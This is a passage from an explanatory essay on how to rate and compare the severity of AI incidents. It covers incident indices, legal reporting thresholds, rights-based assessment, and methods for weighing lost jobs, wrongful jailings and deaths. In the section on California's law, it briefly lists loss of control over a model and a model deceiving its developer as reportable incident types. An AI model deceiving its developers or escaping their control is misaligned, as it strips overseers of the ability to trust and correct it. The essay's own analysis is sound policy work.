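Giudici and colleagues worked with the MIT tracker's severity ratings instead, which is closer to what an assessor needs. Malicious content had the highest AIH for direct harm, at 0.36, and physical harm had 0.27. These convert back to average ratings of about 1.7 and 1.1 out of 5. Physical harm scores low because incidents with no physical harm, which get a rating of 1, far outnumber those that killed or injured people.

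The same researchers then built a second index. For each kind of harm, the tracker rates the direct harm, the indirect harm and the harm that the model infers from the description, and they wanted to use all three together. They did so with a Lorenz zonoid, a version of the curve economists use to show inequality, extended to several dimensions:

1. Count the incidents at each of the five levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. This gives a table with five rows and three columns.
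2. Turn each count into a share of its column, and give each row an extra coordinate of one fifth, since it is one of five levels.
3. Add the rows together in every possible combination, and draw the smallest shape without dents that contains all the resulting points. This shape is the zonoid. It is wide if most incidents share a level and thin if they are spread evenly.
4. Summarise the inequality between the rows in one number, using a form of the Gini index.

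One of their two main versions of the index is:

R = (1 ÷ 2dn²) × sum over all pairs of levels i and j of √(sum over columns s of ((a_is − a_js) ÷ ā_s)²)

Here a_is is the number of incidents at level i in column s, ā_s is the average of that column, n is 5 and d is 3. The sum counts each pair in both directions.

If every incident has the same level in all three columns, R is 0.462, whichever level that is. A thousand incidents that all did negligible damage would score the same as a thousand that all ended in catastrophe, because the formula compares the sizes of the rows without using their order.

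Environmental harm came first in the researchers' ranking, with a score of 0.461, because hardly any such harm was on record. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only one incident has ever been rated above "Negligible" for direct environmental damage. Malicious content, which had the highest average rating for direct harm, came last with 0.359.

Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity or more victims, but they suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve a closer look when setting priorities. With these data, a regulator who followed this suggestion would focus on the category with the least recorded harm. The plain table of counts by level is easy to read and a better guide to priorities.

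### Thresholds in law

Reporting laws use a cruder scale, with two levels: an event either requires a report or it doesn't. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions. The EU AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
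- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The company that provides the system has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other cases. These deadlines make sense as a ranking of urgency, since a failure in a power grid can spread while officials wait, but they are not a ranking of severity.

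The start dates for these duties have been unsettled. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. An assessor should check the current dates for a system before treating a missing report as a breach.

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, even if no one is harmed.

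California's law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An early version of New York's RAISE Act set it at 100 people or $1 billion. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition of an incident instead.

Dividing the dollar threshold by the casualty threshold gives $20 million per casualty in California and $10 million in the early New York text. The comparison is rough because a casualty can be an injury rather than a death, but the official US value of a statistical life lies between the two figures. The legislators' thresholds are therefore much more consistent with that value than the experts' scale is.

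These limits are clear, but many harms fall below them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays under both of California's limits. They prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's rules on digital failures in finance. Its thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 10% of users, a duration of over 24 hours and a cost above €100,000. DORA also requires firms to add up incidents with the same root cause, which would stop a company from treating 500 wrong decisions as 500 separate, trivial incidents.

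### Whether a mistaken dismissal would ever count

Suppose warehouse software mixes up two workers' records and gives one the other's low productivity score. Her employer dismisses her because of the score, and she loses months of pay. The decision is wrong, but it is lawful because she is on probation, when local law doesn't require her employer to give a reason.

California's law wouldn't apply. The warehouse software is probably not a frontier model, and lost wages are neither an injury nor property damage, so even 50,000 such dismissals would fall outside the law's definition.

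The EU Act covers software that employers use to manage workers, including the kind used in her case. But her case fits none of the four outcomes. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a lost salary isn't harm to property in the ordinary sense. The rights outcome requires a breach of a legal obligation, and her employer was allowed to dismiss her.

Her lawyer could also argue that the mixed-up records broke EU data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. That argument would probably fail for a single worker, because the Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 limited the rights outcome to significant interference with fundamental rights on a large scale. Or the lawyer could argue that losing the job made her seriously ill, since the Act includes indirect harm to health, but this would need medical evidence that the dismissal caused the illness. So a lawful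 but mistaken dismissal would almost never count by itself, however badly it harmed the worker.

Five months of wrongful detention might not count either, because one prisoner is hardly "large scale", although the breach of rights would be much easier to show. Gomez and colleagues think the rights outcome is also difficult to apply because a developer would first have to list every relevant obligation and then work out how a breach of each would appear in its data. A company that sells face recognition software may never learn that an innocent person is in jail, whereas a car company knows when one of its cars has killed someone.

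### HUDERIA and scales built on rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a voluntary method called HUDERIA for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024. An assessor studies the system and its setting, consults the people it may affect, rates the possible harms and draws up a plan to reduce them. The rating depends on scale, scope, reversibility and probability. The first three are essentially the components of severity in the United Nations principles.

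An assessor can apply HUDERIA without a death, a billion-dollar loss or proof that a law was broken. The assessor of the warehouse software could ask in advance what a wrong score would do to a worker's livelihood, and whether she could get her job back. This makes HUDERIA much better suited to mistakes that break no law. Its weakness is that the adopted text leaves the severity levels largely to the assessor, so two assessors could both follow the method and rate the same harm differently.

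An earlier proposal, prepared for the Council by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in 2022, did set levels. It scored the gravity of a harm from 1 to 4 and added between half a point and two points for the number of people affected. The top level of gravity included loss of life, irreversible injury and loss of liberty. One death and five months in jail would each score 4.5, with 4 for gravity and 0.5 for the number of people. The 500 lost jobs would score 2.5 or 3.5, depending on whether the assessor considered the damage to the workers' lives temporary or lasting.

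This corrects the worst result of the five-level scale, which had no level that fit the prisoner's case. But it can give very different harms the same score. A night in a cell could get the same 4 for gravity as five months in one, or as a death. The lowest band for numbers covers one to 10,000 people, so an accident that killed 10,000 people would score no higher than one that killed a single pedestrian.

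Both scales have problems because they combine how badly each person was hurt with how many people were hurt. An assessor can avoid this by recording the severity of the harm to each person and then, separately, the number of people harmed. The entry for Lipps would then show a grave loss of liberty for one person, with "162 days" beside it, and the entry for the layoffs would show a moderate loss of livelihood for 500 people.

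## Weighing jobs, liberty and life against one another

Recording the harm to each person separately from the number of people harmed keeps the record accurate, but a regulator with one free inspector still has to decide which case to take first. Suppose three systems have failed. Warehouse software has led to the wrongful dismissal of 200 people, each earning $60,000 a year. A face recognition system has led to ten innocent people being jailed for 150 days each. A driverless van has killed a 35-year-old pedestrian who could have expected to live another 45 years.

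Ranking these failures requires weighing jobs against liberty and life. At least six methods do this, and each includes a judgement that is often hard to see in its unit of measurement.

### Money

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. A man laid off when unemployment is low loses about 1.4 years of pay on average, or $84,000 if he earned $60,000 a year. By these figures, one death equals about 169 lost jobs. The 2024 value of $13.7 million gives nearly the same ratio, 163. A loss of 200 jobs comes to $16.8 million, so it counts as more severe than one death.

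The value of a statistical life, though, covers everything people would miss about being alive, while the $84,000 covers only pay. To make the two comparable, it makes more sense to add to the lost job what the pay figure leaves out, such as distress and damage to health, than to value the pedestrian's death by lost pay too. Her lost pay up to the age of 65, discounted at 5%, would come to about $922,000, equal to 11 lost jobs, and hardly anyone would defend that figure.

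Dollar values are least reliable for the ten jailings. The US government pays at most $50,000 a year for a wrongful federal conviction without a death sentence, and at that rate the jailings come to about $205,000. Converting the jail survey's answers into dollars gives about $5.4 million using assault and $21 million using robbery. The jailings can therefore rank last or first, depending on which crime the assessor uses.

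Official appraisal methods can also understate the harm of job losses. In its guide to appraising British policy, HM Treasury tells analysts to assume that a worker who fills a new job has left another one, so a new project normally adds no employment to the country. This is a sensible guard against inflated promises of job creation, but the same reasoning would count the 200 warehouse dismissals as almost no loss, because the employer would hire replacements.

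### Years of healthy life

Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that an American man who lost a long-held job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. At the midpoint of 1.25 years, 36 job losses would take as many years of life as the pedestrian's death, which took 45. The 200 dismissals would shorten lives by a total of 250 years, as much as five or six deaths like hers.

The number of lost jobs that equal one death depends heavily on the estimate that each lost job takes 1.25 years of life. That estimate gives 36 jobs, while 1.5 years gives 30 and a tenth of a year gives 450. If the warehouse workers were young, had not worked there long and suffered no lasting damage to their health, no number of lost jobs would equal a death. Discounting future health by 1.5% a year has a smaller effect. It raises the number from 36 to about 50, because the workers' lost years come at the end of their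 lives.

This method leaves out liberty. Disability weights measure only ill health, so the ten jailings count as zero unless somebody falls ill. Even if every day in jail counted as a day of life lost, the total would be 1,500 days, or about 4.1 years, less than a tenth of what the pedestrian lost.

### Life satisfaction

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* uses the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, a unit that can include distress as well as illness. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of two estimates.

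The lower estimate starts from the official value of a year in full health, about £70,000. The Treasury assumes that people without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and that a life rated 1 is no better than death. A year of full health is therefore worth seven points, and one point is worth about £10,000. The upper estimate comes from research in which life satisfaction rose by 1.96 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. Dividing average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96 gives about £15,600 per point.

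The same assumptions can turn the example into points:

- **One death:** 45 years × 7 points = 315.
- **One year without work:** 0.46 points, on top of the effect of the lost income.
- **Lost income:** 1.4 years of pay is roughly an 11% cut lasting 20 years. That lowers life satisfaction by 1.96 × ln(1 ÷ 0.89), or about 0.23 points a year, which adds up to 4.6.

A person who loses a job and spends a year out of work therefore loses about 5.0 points, so 63 such job losses equal one death. If an assessor left out the income and used only the 0.46, it would take 685. For the jailings, a fall from 8 to 1 for 150 days would take 2.9 points from each person, so the ten together lose at most 29 points while in jail, plus any they lose after release.

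A major strength of the WELLBY is that it counts a cleaner's misery as much as a banker's, because HM Treasury applies one value at every income. It is also based on what happened to people who lost their jobs, not on guesses about how it would feel. But it assumes that a step from 3 to 4 on the life satisfaction scale is as large as one from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everybody. The level of life satisfaction that should be treated as equivalent to death is also uncertain. A small British study found that people stop preferring life to death at about 2, which would reduce the pedestrian's loss to 270 points. The Treasury recommends established health measures where they exist, so using WELLBYs for a death goes beyond their main purpose.

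Even for one harm, the estimated value can depend on the method. The guidance compares two valuations of sewage flooding inside a home. The WELLBY gives about £145,000 per property, while a survey of what people would pay to avoid it gives £101,500. For sewage outside the home, the figures are about £16,400 and £7,200.

### Direct choices between harms

Stevenson and Mayson compare the choices in their jail survey to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. The ten jailings are as bad as 50 aggravated assaults, by the median answer.

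Their survey covered neither lost jobs nor death. A researcher could add both with one question: what risk of dying today would you accept to avoid losing your job? The conversion is simple:

lost jobs equal to one death = 1 ÷ the risk people accept

No survey has yet measured the risk people would accept in this example, but the formula is a useful check on the other methods. If 36 lost jobs equal a death, a worker should accept a one-in-36 chance of dying this afternoon to keep her job, which few would do. If most people refused any risk above one in 1,000, it would take 1,000 lost jobs to equal a death.

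People handle small probabilities badly, so such answers would need careful testing. They would also vary with circumstances. A worker with three children and no savings might accept far more risk than one whose partner earns well. Averaging the answers would hide these differences in how severe the harm is for different people.

### Weights from criminal sentences

Courts already rank harms when they sentence people. The Police Foundation (2017), a British think tank, reported that opinion was moving towards court sentences as the most democratically "objective" way to compare offences. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud) turns this idea into a measure that multiplies each crime by a number of days in prison.

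The index uses the starting point in the sentencing guidelines instead of the average sentence, because actual sentences also reflect the offender's record. According to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?*, homicide scores 5,475, the number of days in its 15-year starting point. Offences that lead to a fine score 1, 2 or 3, originally based on how many days someone on the minimum wage would need to work to pay the fine. The centre later reconsidered these scores because wages and other assumptions had changed. Updating them would have raised the top score to 5.4, close to the score for a community order. The centre kept the old scores so that a community order, the more serious penalty, would still score clearly higher than a fine.

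A rival measure from Britain's Office for National Statistics weights crimes by the average sentence actually imposed. Weights in its prototype ranged from 3 for possessing cannabis to 7,979 for homicide. Ashby applied both measures to the same tasks, such as choosing which crimes and areas to prioritize, and found substantially different results.

For the three failures, the main difficulty is that sentences depend on blame as well as harm. The Sentencing Council's *Causing death by dangerous driving* sets starting points of 12, six or three years, depending on the driver's culpability, so the same pedestrian's death could count as 4,380, 2,190 or 1,095 days. A draft of the Council's *Causing death by careless or inconsiderate driving* allows a sentence as light as a community order for a driver who was merely careless.

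Wrongly dismissing someone is normally not a crime, so all 200 dismissals score zero. The jailings may score zero too, because officers who act on a valid warrant have usually not committed false imprisonment. For those who do commit it, the Sentencing Council's *Kidnap/ False Imprisonment* gives a range from a community order to 16 years in custody.

The index scores crimes in prison days, but the detainees' 1,500 days shouldn't be entered directly. The 15-year starting point for homicide is based on how long a court thinks a killer should serve, not on whether the victim would have found 15 years in prison as bad as death. Entering the 1,500 days directly would rank the jailings above the least culpable death by dangerous driving and put them at 27% of a homicide. The index is good for ranking crimes and suspects, and London's police use it to decide which men suspected of violence against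 women to pursue first, but it can't weigh harms that involve no crime.

### A fixed order

The last method ranks harms by their effect on life first, then liberty, then livelihood, and uses a lower category only to break a tie in the higher ones. Because it needs no exchange rate between categories, no number of saved jobs can offset a death, and the company that caused the harm has no weights to adjust in its own favour.

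Strictly ranking life above liberty and liberty above jobs still sets an exchange rate, because it means no number of lost jobs equals a death. This is unworkable for future risks. Almost everything people do carries some risk of death, and a one-in-a-billion chance of a death would outrank the certain ruin of 10,000 families. The ranking is easier to defend for harm that has already happened, because probability no longer matters. Even then, a single wrongful night in a cell would outrank those 10,000 ruined families. Avoiding that result requires a minimum severity for each category, and setting those minimums requires the same comparison between categories that the ranking was meant to avoid.

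### Which assumption changes the ranking

| Method | 200 dismissals | Ten jailings | One death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $16.8 million | $0.2 million to $21 million | $14.2 million |
| Years of healthy life | 0 to 250 | 0 to 4.1 | 45 |
| Life satisfaction, in points | About 1,000 | Up to 29 while inside | 315 |
| Prison days | 0 | 0, or 1,500 if entered directly | 1,095 to 4,380 for dangerous driving |
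| Fixed order | Third | Second | First |

Only the table's second row includes early deaths after job loss, which makes the comparison uneven in one respect. Those deaths can also be added to the money and life satisfaction rows. Spreading the value of a statistical life evenly over 45 years gives about $316,000 a year, so 1.25 lost years add about $394,000 to the $84,000. In life satisfaction, 1.25 lost years at seven points a year add 8.75 points to the 5.0.

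| Method | Lost jobs equal to one death if each costs 1.25 years of life | If it costs none |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 169 |
| Years of healthy life | 36 | No number is enough |
| Life satisfaction | 23 | 63 |

The comparison between jobs and death therefore depends most on how much losing a job shortens a person's life. If the loss is 1.25 years, three quite different methods give results within a factor of two of each other, but if it is zero, their results disagree completely. The 1.25-year figure comes from long-serving men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, and it may not apply to warehouse workers whom software selected individually for dismissal.

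In five of the six cells, 200 dismissals outweigh the death. Many people would still say that killing the pedestrian was worse, so either the calculation or their intuition leaves something out.

### A published exchange rate

Most severity scales leave these trade-offs implicit, but *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) states its own. It adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. For each of six severity levels, its table lists deaths, dollars and people out of work for a year or more. The last two columns below come from dividing the paper's figures.

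| Level begins at | Damage | People out of work | Dollars per death | Jobs per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | $10 million | 300 | $10 million | 300 |
| 20 deaths | $200 million | 6,000 | $10 million | 300 |
| 700 deaths | $7 billion | 200,000 | $10 million | 286 |
| 40,000 deaths | $40 billion | 12 million | $1 million | 300 |
| 3.5 million deaths | $35 trillion | 15,000 | $10 million | 0.004 |
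| 500 million deaths | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | $0.8 million | None given |

At the first three levels, one death consistently equals $10 million or about 300 lost jobs. The dollar figure at the fourth level is a tenth of the $400 billion that would fit this pattern. The fifth level equates 3.5 million deaths with 15,000 lost jobs, which must be a mistake, because the pattern would require about a billion. The dollar figure at the top level also breaks the pattern, but this may be deliberate, since $10 million per death would come to $5,000 trillion, far more than the value of everything people own.

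Wisakanto and colleagues set the death thresholds by multiplying Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The first product is 21, followed by 21 × 34 = 714 and 714 × 55 = 39,270, which they round to 20, 700 and 40,000. They chose this sequence because it grows faster and faster, as they expect harm to do when it spreads through society, and because it gave levels of a practical size. They then "translated" deaths into equal levels of other harms. In explaining the table, they give no reason why a death should match $10 million or 300 jobs.

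The $10 million figure is close to official American values for a life, but the 300 jobs are harder to justify. Together they put a lost job at about $33,000, well under half the average loss of $84,000. At $84,000 per job, a death worth $10 million would equal 119 lost jobs.

The pedestrian's death reaches the first level of this scale. The 200 dismissals reach it if the assessor counts the $16.8 million in damage, but not if the assessor counts people out of work. The scale has no column for jailings, so they would have to be converted into dollars to qualify, which brings its own problems. Anyone can find these faults in a few minutes because the scale gives its figures. A scale that only labels harms "moderate" or "severe" can contain worse trade-offs, and nobody can check them.

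### Whether many smaller harms can outweigh a death

All these sums add up losses that fall on different people, a step philosophers have argued about for half a century. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek asked who should get a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin, so that all six had the same chance. In his view, nobody suffers the total. Each of the 200 dismissed workers lost one job, and the pedestrian lost far more than any of them.

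Tossing a coin to decide which group to save gives no weight to the extra people in the larger group. If a choice between two people calls for a coin toss, then tossing a coin after a third person joins one side treats her as though she weren't there. T. M. Scanlon used an argument of this kind in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* to defend saving the larger group when everyone faces a similar harm. A defender of Taurek can answer that each person did count, because each got an equal chance, but few people would toss a coin to choose between saving one person and saving a million.

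Scanlon rejected the idea that small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a large harm to one person. In his example, a technician called Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him however many are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that comes close to his.

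Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough mild headaches could outweigh a death. One of his arguments is that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people don't think society must impose one, even though drivers gain only convenience from the higher limit. He also used a chain of comparisons in which some number of people losing both legs is worse than one death, some larger number losing one leg is worse than that, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who accepts every step, and that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, has to accept the conclusion.

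The best answer to the first argument is that drivers share both the risk and the benefit, whereas Jones would suffer for other people's entertainment. This answer applies only partly to the pedestrian, whose benefit may be limited to having parcels delivered by the same vans. To refute the chain argument, an opponent has to explain which step fails and why, and nobody has done this to general satisfaction.

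Alex Voorhoeve proposed a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). On his view, a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if a person facing the smaller harm could reasonably choose to avoid it rather than save a stranger from the larger one. If a warehouse worker could either keep her job or save the pedestrian's life, most people would probably say that she must give up the job. If they are right, lost jobs don't count against a death, whether there are 200 or 200,000 of them. But many people would let a man refuse to spend 150 days in jail to save a stranger's life. If that refusal is reasonable, enough jailings could outweigh a death.

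This test matches common intuitions better than either extreme, but it can produce circular judgments. Suppose 100 jailings outweigh one death, and 5,000 lost jobs outweigh 100 jailings. Then 5,000 lost jobs should outweigh one death, but under the test no number of lost jobs can. Voorhoeve can reply that the test is for deciding whom to help in a given choice, not for ranking outcomes. That reply is fair for a rescuer, but it gives little help to a regulator who needs a ranking.

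The test is more useful for filtering harms than for ranking them. Before adding anything up, an assessor can ask whether each harm is serious enough to weigh against the gravest one. A delayed payslip or a lost afternoon clearly fails. A dismissal might well pass if it makes a worker lose her home or a year of her life.

### Whether such harms can be compared at all

All of the positions so far assume that a day of freedom and a month's pay can at least be ranked. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz denied that this is always possible. Someone might be unable to decide whether 150 days in jail is worse than a dismissal that costs $84,000. If the two were exactly equal, cutting the loss to $83,000 would make the dismissal the lesser harm, but most undecided people would stay undecided. Raz would therefore call the two harms incomparable, since neither is worse and they aren't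 equal.

Ruth Chang answered in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with an argument that fits this case well. A dismissal that costs one day's pay is plainly less bad than 150 days in jail, so the two kinds of harm can be compared. If the loss then grows a dollar at a time, it is hard to believe that one more dollar could make comparison impossible. Chang concludes that the harms remain comparable throughout, and that in the hard cases between the extremes they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

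Her argument resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, where each step seems acceptable but the conclusion is false. Critics can therefore say that "worse" is simply vague in borderline cases, as "heap" is. Raz's defenders can add that he claimed only that some pairs of harms are incomparable, not all of them.

In practice, the three views lead to much the same conclusions. Each allows firm rankings when the difference between harms is large, but no ranking when it is small. Reporting a single exchange rate, such as 169 jobs per death, is a mistake if it implies that every pair of harms can be ranked. If a ranking changes when the rate moves from 169 to 210, the difference is probably too small to justify one.

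### Whether the worst-off count for more

Losing $84,000 is worse for someone with no savings than for someone with a paid-off house, and any good measure of severity should capture that difference. The priority view, as Derek Parfit called it in a 1991 lecture, is the separate claim that an equally severe loss matters more morally if the person was already badly off.

HM Treasury has a formula for the first point. It multiplies a gain or loss of income by a weight:

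weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

The 1.3 is an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. A group on half the national median has a weight of about 2.5, and one on twice the median about 0.4.

Suppose the warehouse workers earn $30,000, half of an assumed median of $60,000. Each loses 1.4 years of pay, or $42,000, so without weights 338 lost jobs equal one death. With the weight, each loss counts as about $103,000, and the number falls to 137. The 200 dismissals therefore rank below the death without the weight and above it with the weight. The Treasury requires analysts to show both results. This is a good rule, because a reader who sees only one can't tell how much the weight changed it.

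The main objection to giving the worst-off extra weight is that it can favour a small loss to one person over a much larger loss to someone slightly better off. Supporters can reply that a moderate weight rarely does this. A harder problem is deciding who the worst-off are. The warehouse workers may have been worst off before the failures, but afterwards it is surely the pedestrian, who was killed. Anyone who gives the workers' losses extra weight on these grounds has to explain why her death shouldn't get extra weight too.

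### Taking the worst harm or adding them up

The same dispute arises when one incident causes several harms. If one company's faulty identity software caused all three failures, an assessor could rate the incident by its worst harm or by the sum of its harms.

Wisakanto and colleagues take the highest risk level across the scenarios they assess, so that milder ones can't lower the rating. This works well as an alarm because it quickly puts a fatal incident first. Once somebody has ranked the harms, it also doesn't require deciding how many of one equal another. But under this rule the company's incident rates the same as the pedestrian's death alone. If the company prevented every dismissal and jailing next time, but another pedestrian died, its rating wouldn't improve. The rule also places any number of ruined families below one death, so it would rank the Dutch benefits scandal below a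 single fatal crash unless someone proved that the scandal had killed somebody.

Adding up losses gives every victim some weight, which makes it the better rule for choosing between repairs. But it can mislead by letting many small losses outweigh a death. If a payroll fault costs two million people $10 each in bank charges, the total of $20 million exceeds the value of a statistical life. Voorhoeve's filter would exclude that case. Adding up can also count the same loss twice, for example when lost earnings are added to survey answers about jail that may already include them. The figure of 0.46 points for unemployment avoids this because researchers estimated it after allowing for income and health.

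A sum can also look more precise than its parts are. Adding $14.2 million for the death, $16.8 million for the jobs and $0.2 million to $21 million for the jailings gives a total between $31 million and $52 million, and most of that range comes from one unsettled conversion in valuing the jailings.

Neither rule should replace the list of harms. An assessor can use the worst harm to decide how urgently to act, then use the number of people at each level of gravity to decide what to fix. If a sum is necessary, the assessor should calculate it after applying the filter and report its range.

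### How to report the comparison

The report on the three failures should first state each harm in its own units: 200 people dismissed, with their lost pay and months out of work; ten people held for 150 days each; and one person dead at 35. Readers can still use these figures even if they reject every later conversion of one harm into another.

The weights come next, each with a source and a reason. A trade union or an insurer can challenge a statement like "We counted $84,000 per lost job and no effect on life expectancy", but not a severity score of 7.3 alone.

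The report should then show where the ranking flips. HM Treasury asks for something similar when it compares policies. It calls the point at which a changed assumption would overturn the result a switching value. For the 200 dismissals and the death, the switching values are:

- **Money:** an average loss of $71,000 per worker.
- **Years of healthy life:** 0.225 years per worker, or about 82 days.
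- **Life satisfaction:** about 1.6 points for one year per worker.

If the loss per worker is above these figures, the dismissals rank as the more severe harm. Readers can judge more easily whether losing a job shortens a life by 82 days than whether 200 jobs are worth a death. If the evidence doesn't show whether the loss is above or below these figures, the report should call the ranking undecided.

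The people affected should have a say in the weights, preferably before anyone knows which company or agency will benefit. Asking them to choose directly between harms is probably the best format, because it doesn't require putting a price on each harm. The sample should include people who have been dismissed, people who have been in jail, and people who have survived a serious crash or lost a relative in one. If the sample mirrored the incident, with 200 workers, ten former detainees and one bereaved family, counting votes equally would be a mistake because the workers would outvote everyone else. Each group's answers should be reported separately, since disagreement between groups is itself a finding. The pedestrian can't take part, and her relatives can speak only about their own loss and what they know of hers. Questions about death should therefore also go to members of the public, who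 face the same risk she did.

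## Comparing the stakes of whole deployments

Weighing a dismissal against a death helps a regulator rank failures that have already happened. To decide whether a system should stay in use, she also needs to know how much harm it is likely to do over, say, the next year. That figure is the expected harm of the deployment:

expected harm = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × average harm per uncaught error

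Catching an error means correcting it before it hurts anyone. For example, a recruiter may reinstate a wrongly rejected application, or a detective may check an alibi before making an arrest. A second machine, such as a robotaxi's backup braking system, can also catch errors.

### Three deployments with invented inputs

The inputs below are illustrative and describe no real employer, police force or taxi company.

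| Over one year | Applicant screening | Police face search | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100,000 applications | 50,000 searches | 200 million trips |
| Error rate | 4% | 2% | 0.0002% |
| Errors | 4,000 qualified applicants rejected | 1,000 false leads | 400 dangerous mistakes |
| Share not caught | 90% | 1% | 5% |
| Uncaught errors | 3,600 | 10 | 20 |
| Average harm of each | 0.1 lost jobs | 30 days in jail | 0.3 deaths |
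| Expected harm | 360 lost jobs | 300 days in jail | 6 deaths |
| In money | $24 million | $0.04 million to $4.2 million | $85 million |
| In life satisfaction points | 1,440 | 6 | 1,890 |

Each lost job counts as $66,700, the figure used for the rejected nurse, or about four points of life satisfaction. Each death counts as $14.2 million, or 315 points. Estimates for jail range from the US federal compensation rate to the value obtained by pricing the jail survey's answers as robberies.

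The taxis do the most expected harm of the three systems on both common scales, though a buyer who compared only error rates would call them the safest by a wide margin. They make a dangerous mistake on one trip in 500,000, while the screening software gets one application in 25 wrong, a rate 20,000 times as high. But an uncaught taxi error costs about $4.3 million on average, compared with $6,700 for the screening software, and the taxis are used 2,000 times as often.

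The ranking of the deployments depends as much on how heavily each is used as on the technology. If the screening software handled 355,000 applications a year, the harm from lost jobs would equal the harm from deaths, measured in money. Measured in life satisfaction, the two would be equal at about 131,000 applications a year.

The face search column also omits every harm of a wrongful arrest except days in jail. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a 38-year-old man, "Nick", who lost $45,000 as well as his liberty. A court separated him from his daughter for a time, and a police report on the case still existed after a judge ordered it expunged.

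### The share of errors that nobody catches

Deployers usually know how often they use a system, and laboratory tests give some idea of its error rate. The share of errors that nobody catches is harder to find out. The table assumes that police catch 99% of false leads. If they caught 95%, the same software would lead to 50 wrongful arrests instead of 10.

A written rule is weak evidence that people catch a system's errors. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He says in his lawsuit that the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville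 police show how not to use facial recognition*, traces wrongful arrests in Florida to officers who treated possible matches as probable cause.

Auditors can measure this share directly. They could submit applications from fictitious, clearly qualified candidates to a hiring system and count how many wrongful rejections the recruiters reverse. For face search, they could sample false matches and check how far each one got before someone noticed the error.

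They would need to repeat the test after every upgrade, because people may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Suppose a new version halves the error rate of the face search from 2% to 1%, but detectives check less carefully and miss 2% of false leads instead of 1%. The force would still arrest ten innocent people a year.

### What the average hides

Six expected deaths a year could mean about six fatal crashes every year, or a 1% chance each year that a faulty software update kills 600 people at once. Both average six deaths a year, but in the second case the company has a 90% chance of going its first ten years without a death, and that clean record would not reveal the risk. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their average reliability score for a similar reason. An assessor should therefore report the worst plausible outcome and its rough probability alongside the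 average.

An average can also hide harm to one group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

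Analyzing each position separately gave a different result. In about 11% of positions, Black applicants were recommended at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. Recommending every group at the rate of the most successful one would have passed about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates. These counts come much closer to measuring harm than any ratio does, though they are probably too low because most applicants did not state their race.

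Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York's guidance on Local Law 144 seems to tell auditors to merge data from different positions and even different employers. An auditor who followed it could miss all of this.

### When many organisations share the same errors

The formula counts each error separately, so it gives the same result whether 3,600 wrongful rejections fall on 3,600 people once each or on 360 people ten times each. People rejected once will mostly find work elsewhere, but many of those rejected ten times may run out of savings before they do.

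When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, which is called algorithmic monoculture, the same person is more likely to be rejected repeatedly. Researchers use the term outcome homogenisation for this pattern, in which the same people get bad outcomes from one system after another. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which every firm interviews the top scorers on one shared algorithm, so each applicant gets the same answer from every firm.

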